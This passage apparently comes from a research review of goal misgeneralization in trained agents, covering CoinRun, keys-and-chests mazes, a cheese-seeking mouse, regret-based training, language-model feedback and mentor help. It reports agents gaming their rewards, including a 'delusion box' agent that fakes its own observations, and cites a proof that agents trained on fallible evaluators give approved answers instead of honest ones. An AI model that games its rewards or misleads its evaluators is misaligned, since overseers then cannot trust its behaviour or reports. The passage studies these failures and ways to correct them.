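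$$J = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \lVert \hat z_p - z_{p,\text{goal}} \rVert^2.$$

This is enough for a goal such as "make the table look like this", but not for "bring me that cup, wherever it is now", because the goal picture would have to show the cup in a particular place.

Pretraining therefore seems to account for most of the planners' robustness to new colours and lighting, while slots made a large difference in the robot policies. This is likely because the two kinds of system choose their targets differently. A planner's cost formula specifies which outcome to pursue. A policy trained on demonstrations must learn which parts of its input matter, and a few slots contain fewer irrelevant details for it to rely on than hundreds of patches do. If that is right, slots help mainly with the third premise, by making the right target easier to learn.

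Neither comparison tests whether a goal follows an object, because the researchers changed how scenes looked but did not test whether the policy would go to the target's usual place or its new one. To test this directly, a researcher could train two policies on the same pretrained features, one with slots and one with patches, using recordings in which a yellow line always lies in the same corner. The researcher would then move, recolour and replace the line. By Singh and Kanjilal's reasoning, both policies would often return to the corner, because a policy can succeed in training without following a slot whose position never changes.

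## Whether object-directed goals survive a changed environment

A goal attached to an object should still work when the surroundings change. In CoinRun, touching the coin earns 10 points wherever the coin is and whatever the background looks like. The coin's position and colour go with the reward only while the level designers keep them fixed.

An imaginary level has ten places where a coin could lie. In training, a yellow coin always lies in place 10 and nothing else is yellow. The agent can visit one place per episode, and it guesses if it finds nothing to head for. The table gives its success rate after various changes.

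| Change | Goal: place 10 | Goal: anything yellow | Goal: the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The coin lies in a random place | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| The coin lies in a random place and turns blue | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Yellow things fill the other nine places | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| The coin earns nothing, and a green gem in place 4 earns the reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first four rows, the goal attached to the coin does at least as well as the others. In the last row, they all fail. The argument for attaching goals to objects therefore holds only if the change leaves the link between the object and the reward intact. It also requires that the agent attached its goal to the object that earns the reward, and agents can attach their goals to the wrong object.

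### More keys than chests

Langosco and colleagues tested this with a maze game that contains keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by touching it, and uses up one key to open each chest it touches. Only opening a chest earns a reward. With $K$ keys and $C$ chests, the agent can open at most $\min(K, C)$ chests.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every extra key let the agent open one more chest. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, and it earned much less reward than in training. The researchers suggest that it learned to collect keys because they gave it more frequent feedback than chests did and were still correlated with reward.

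The numbers of keys and chests changed between the two sets of mazes, but their appearance did not, so a misleading place or colour cannot explain this failure. An agent with a perfect slot for every key would have collected the surplus keys too, because its goal would still have been attached to the wrong objects.

Appearance also seems to have played a part. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these pictures instead of opening the remaining chests. Its goal may have been attached to anything that looked like a key. Correcting that would have kept the agent away from the pictures, but it would still have collected too many keys.

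The agent might also have been pursuing chests all along and overestimated how many keys it needed. A researcher could test this by removing every chest from the maze. An agent that collects keys only to open chests would have no reason to pick any up.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues created a simpler case, in which a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that usually lies on a dish. When the cheese and dish were apart in fewer than about 1% of training levels, ordinary training could produce a mouse that went to the dish. The mouse's input was a grid of yes-or-no entries with no colours, so it could not have mistaken one for the other because of their colour.

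An agent can attach its goal to the wrong object, including another agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for visiting marked locations in the right order and penalties for the wrong order. It learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers gave it a partner that visited the locations in the worst possible order, the agent followed that partner too and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its input included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. An agent that was worse at tracking moving things would have earned more with this partner.

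### Counterfeit and worthless coins

An object that was the right target in training can also stop being the right one. Suppose a designer trains a robot to fetch coins because she wants to spend them, and somebody leaves a metal disc painted yellow on the floor. A robot that pursues round yellow patches will bring her the disc, while one that pursues coins should leave it if it can tell the difference. If the disc looks exactly like a coin, the coin-pursuing robot would need other evidence, such as a memory of somebody putting the disc there.

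Now suppose the government withdraws the coin from circulation. The coin is still the same piece of metal, with the same appearance and location, so a robot whose goal is attached to any of these will keep fetching it. A goal attached to a kind of object would prevent this only if the designer had defined the kind by what shops accept.

The designer may also be happy with any coin. A robot whose goal was one particular coin would then waste her time by walking past another at its feet to follow the original out of the door, though she would want it to do this if the coin were a keepsake.

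For some tasks, a place or a surface feature is the right target. A robot told to wait by the fire exit should go there whatever people have left beside it, and a robot that picks ripe tomatoes can reasonably go by colour. No type of attachment generalises best for every task. A goal generalises well when changes in the environment redirect the agent exactly when the designer would want it to pursue something different.

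Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that correct rewards do not guarantee this match. They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both goals in every training situation. For example, an environment with one coin in every level is ambiguous between "fetch any coin" and "fetch the coin you saw first". If a training method may return any agent that is fully capable in an ambiguous environment, it may return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof applies to goals about places, colours and objects.

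The result shows only that a wrong goal is possible, and it does not account for the inductive biases of real training methods. A designer could in principle use such a bias to get the goal she wants, but she would have to know what the bias was.

### Utility over observations and over the world

Theorists have asked a related question about agents whose goals a designer writes as a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. They ask whether the function's input should be the agent's observations or the things in the world that those observations are about.

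Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider an agent that judges whether it has reached its goal from its observations alone:

$$u(h) = g(o_1, \dots, o_{|h|}).$$

Here $h$ is the history of the agent's actions and observations, $o_1$ to $o_{|h|}$ are the observations, and $g$ equals 1 when they satisfy the goal and 0 otherwise. Ring and Orseau then give the agent a *delusion box*, a device that can replace its observations with any others the agent chooses. The function $g$ scores an invented observation the same as a real one, so the agent will use the box whenever that is quicker.

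In their set-up, each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. Suppose the agent needs ten actions to reach the goal in the world, while the box could satisfy $g$ in one step with an invented observation. Acting in the world is then worth at most $2^{-10}$, and using the box is worth $2^{-1}$ if the box exists. The agent will try the box if it thinks the chance that the box exists is greater than $2^{-9}$, or 1 in 512.

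A robot that pursues anything yellow in its camera image has a similar weakness, because it could satisfy its goal by putting a yellow filter over the lens. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes calculating utility in two steps to avoid such problems. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, then calculates utility from the model. In outline,

$$\hat m = \text{infer}(h), \qquad u(h) = U(\hat m).$$

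If $U$ gives a high score to models in which the robot is holding a coin, the filter doesn't help, because an accurate model would contain a filter and no coin. A coin behind a wall can still count, since it can be in the model while it is out of view.

The proposal depends on the agent's model being accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. The designer also has to write $U$ before the agent has learned its model, so she must describe a coin in a way that will match whatever structure in the model ends up representing coins.

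Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, explains why this match is difficult. He describes a person as an agent with a model of causes and effects, who chooses an action $A$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid do(A)].$$

The variables $X$ describe the world according to the person's model, and $do(A)$ means that the person carries out action $A$. Most of the variables are *latent*, meaning the person infers them without observing them directly. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers located from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846.

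People care about the actual values of latent variables as well as their own estimates of them. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if they will never find out. But a variable in a person's model may correspond to nothing in the world, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts. The *pointers problem* is Wentworth's name for the difficulty of working out what, if anything, such variables correspond to.

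A real coin and a perfect counterfeit produce the same observations, so $g$ must give them the same utility, while $u(X)$ can give them different ones. But to use $u(X)$ in a robot, a designer would have to find the part of the robot's model that represents real coins. If the model has slots, she would need to know that the relevant slot contains the whole coin and nothing else.

A better utility function alone would not have fixed the failure in CoinRun, because the game already rewards the agent for touching the coin itself, not for an image that looks like one.

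### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

The most direct way to change what an agent pursues is to train it in situations where the right goal and the wrong one require different actions. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels was enough to make agents much more likely to pursue it. But the designer has to know which situations to add. Abdel Sadek and colleagues automate the search by looking for levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own:

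$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is a level and $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ can expect there. In *minimax regret* training, an adversary chooses a mixture of levels $\Lambda$ to make the agent's regret as large as possible, and the agent learns to make it as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\; G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner in all but one of every 1,000 levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner has an average regret of only 0.001 in ordinary training, but an adversary that chooses only levels where the cheese is elsewhere raises it to 1.

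The researchers prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, its return after deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, for any mixture of levels that the adversary could have chosen. In their main setting, the agent can observe the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of it has at most $\varepsilon$ regret on any such mixture, including the one it meets after training.

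In practice, an adversary has to find the unusual levels and estimate their regret. The researchers compared ordinary training on randomly drawn levels with two regret-based methods: one that replays high-regret levels, and ACCEL, which also makes edited copies of levels. The cheese was usually in the corner. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to pursue the cheese reliably only once it was elsewhere in about 10% of levels, while 1% was enough with the regret-based methods.

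ACCEL did best when it could calculate the highest possible return exactly. In that case, it succeeded in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 was informative. When no levels were informative, it succeeded only if its edits could create informative ones.

One of the environments was a version of keys and chests, with three keys and ten chests in most training levels and ten keys and three chests in the test levels. When ACCEL had to estimate regret from experience, it did worse here than ordinary training. The estimate was the best return the agent had earned in a level minus its current return. If a level allows 3 points, but the agent has never earned more than 1 there and still earns 1, the true regret is 2 but the estimate is 0. The adversary is then likely to drop a level that the agent could learn from.

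When it works, this method changes what the goal is attached to. The researchers tested agents with the cheese in 122 different places in one maze, and those trained with better adversaries or more informative levels did well with the cheese in more of those places. But the adversary can only distinguish between goals that call for different behaviour in some available level. These levels varied the position of the cheese without recolouring it or adding a copy, so they could not teach the mouse whether to pursue a colour, a kind of object or one particular object. The method also needs correct rewards in unusual levels, so a designer would have to decide whether counterfeit coins count before using it.

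### Feedback from a language model

Nait El Barj and Sautory used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to correct a mouse that had trained with its cheese near the top right corner. They paused training after two thirds of its 75 million steps and gave the model text descriptions of 300 of the mouse's routes. In 80% of their queries, the model's output stated that the mouse could not tell the cheese from its usual location, and it included a suggestion to move the cheese.

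The researchers used such mazes to collect 158 routes, not to train the mouse. GPT-4 compared these routes in pairs, and the researchers trained a reward model on its preferences. They then continued training the mouse in the original mazes, using the new reward.

With the feedback, the mouse did better in mazes with randomly placed cheese for seven of the ten training region sizes tested. The improvement was largest when the cheese had appeared anywhere in a four-by-four region. When the cheese had always been in one place, the feedback made no difference. A better language model probably wouldn't have helped in that case, because going to the cheese and going to the corner required the same movements in every maze where the mouse continued to learn.

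It isn't clear how much the feedback changed the mouse's goal. Nait El Barj and Sautory report that the agent learned a location instead of a feature of the cheese, however they trained it. The higher scores may therefore come from a weaker attachment to the corner or from more exploration. Late correction may also leave an earlier goal in place, as happened when Brown and Young trained agents in two stages.

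The judge can also introduce mistakes. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese 77% of the time, although it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent can learn to predict an evaluator's mistakes, every fully capable agent trained on that evaluator's feedback will give the answers the evaluator would approve instead of honest ones. Their proof concerns agents that answer questions, but a mouse trained on a language model's preferences could also learn to take routes that the model wrongly prefers.

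### Asking for help

An agent can also keep its wrong goal and hand over control when something looks unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested this in CoinRun. One agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level, and an expert trained with the coin in random places. The first agent then played levels with randomly placed coins, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

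The researchers first had the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. The agent then reached the coin more often than when it played alone, even when it rarely asked. But it mostly asked at the wall on the far right, after it had already passed the coin, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of the level.

They then used a program that detects unusual inputs, applied either to the screen image or to the agent's internal representation of it. This worked better, but no method clearly beat asking the expert for help equally often at random moments. Random requests probably did well because many of them came early, while the expert could still guide the agent to the coin.

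To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. One received the screen image and called the expert in 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation and called the expert in 6.1% of steps when a coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to call near ledges, where coins often lay in its training levels.

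Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, strengthening an internal pathway, which helped the robot policy $\pi_{0.5}$ reach moved objects, would not help here because there would be no information about the coin to amplify. But the evidence comes from a representation late in the network, and earlier layers might still represent the coin, just as channels in the middle of the maze network tracked the cheese.

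Even perfectly timed requests to the expert would only catch failures, because the expert's actions do not change the agent's weights. The agent will still run past the next coin if nobody answers.
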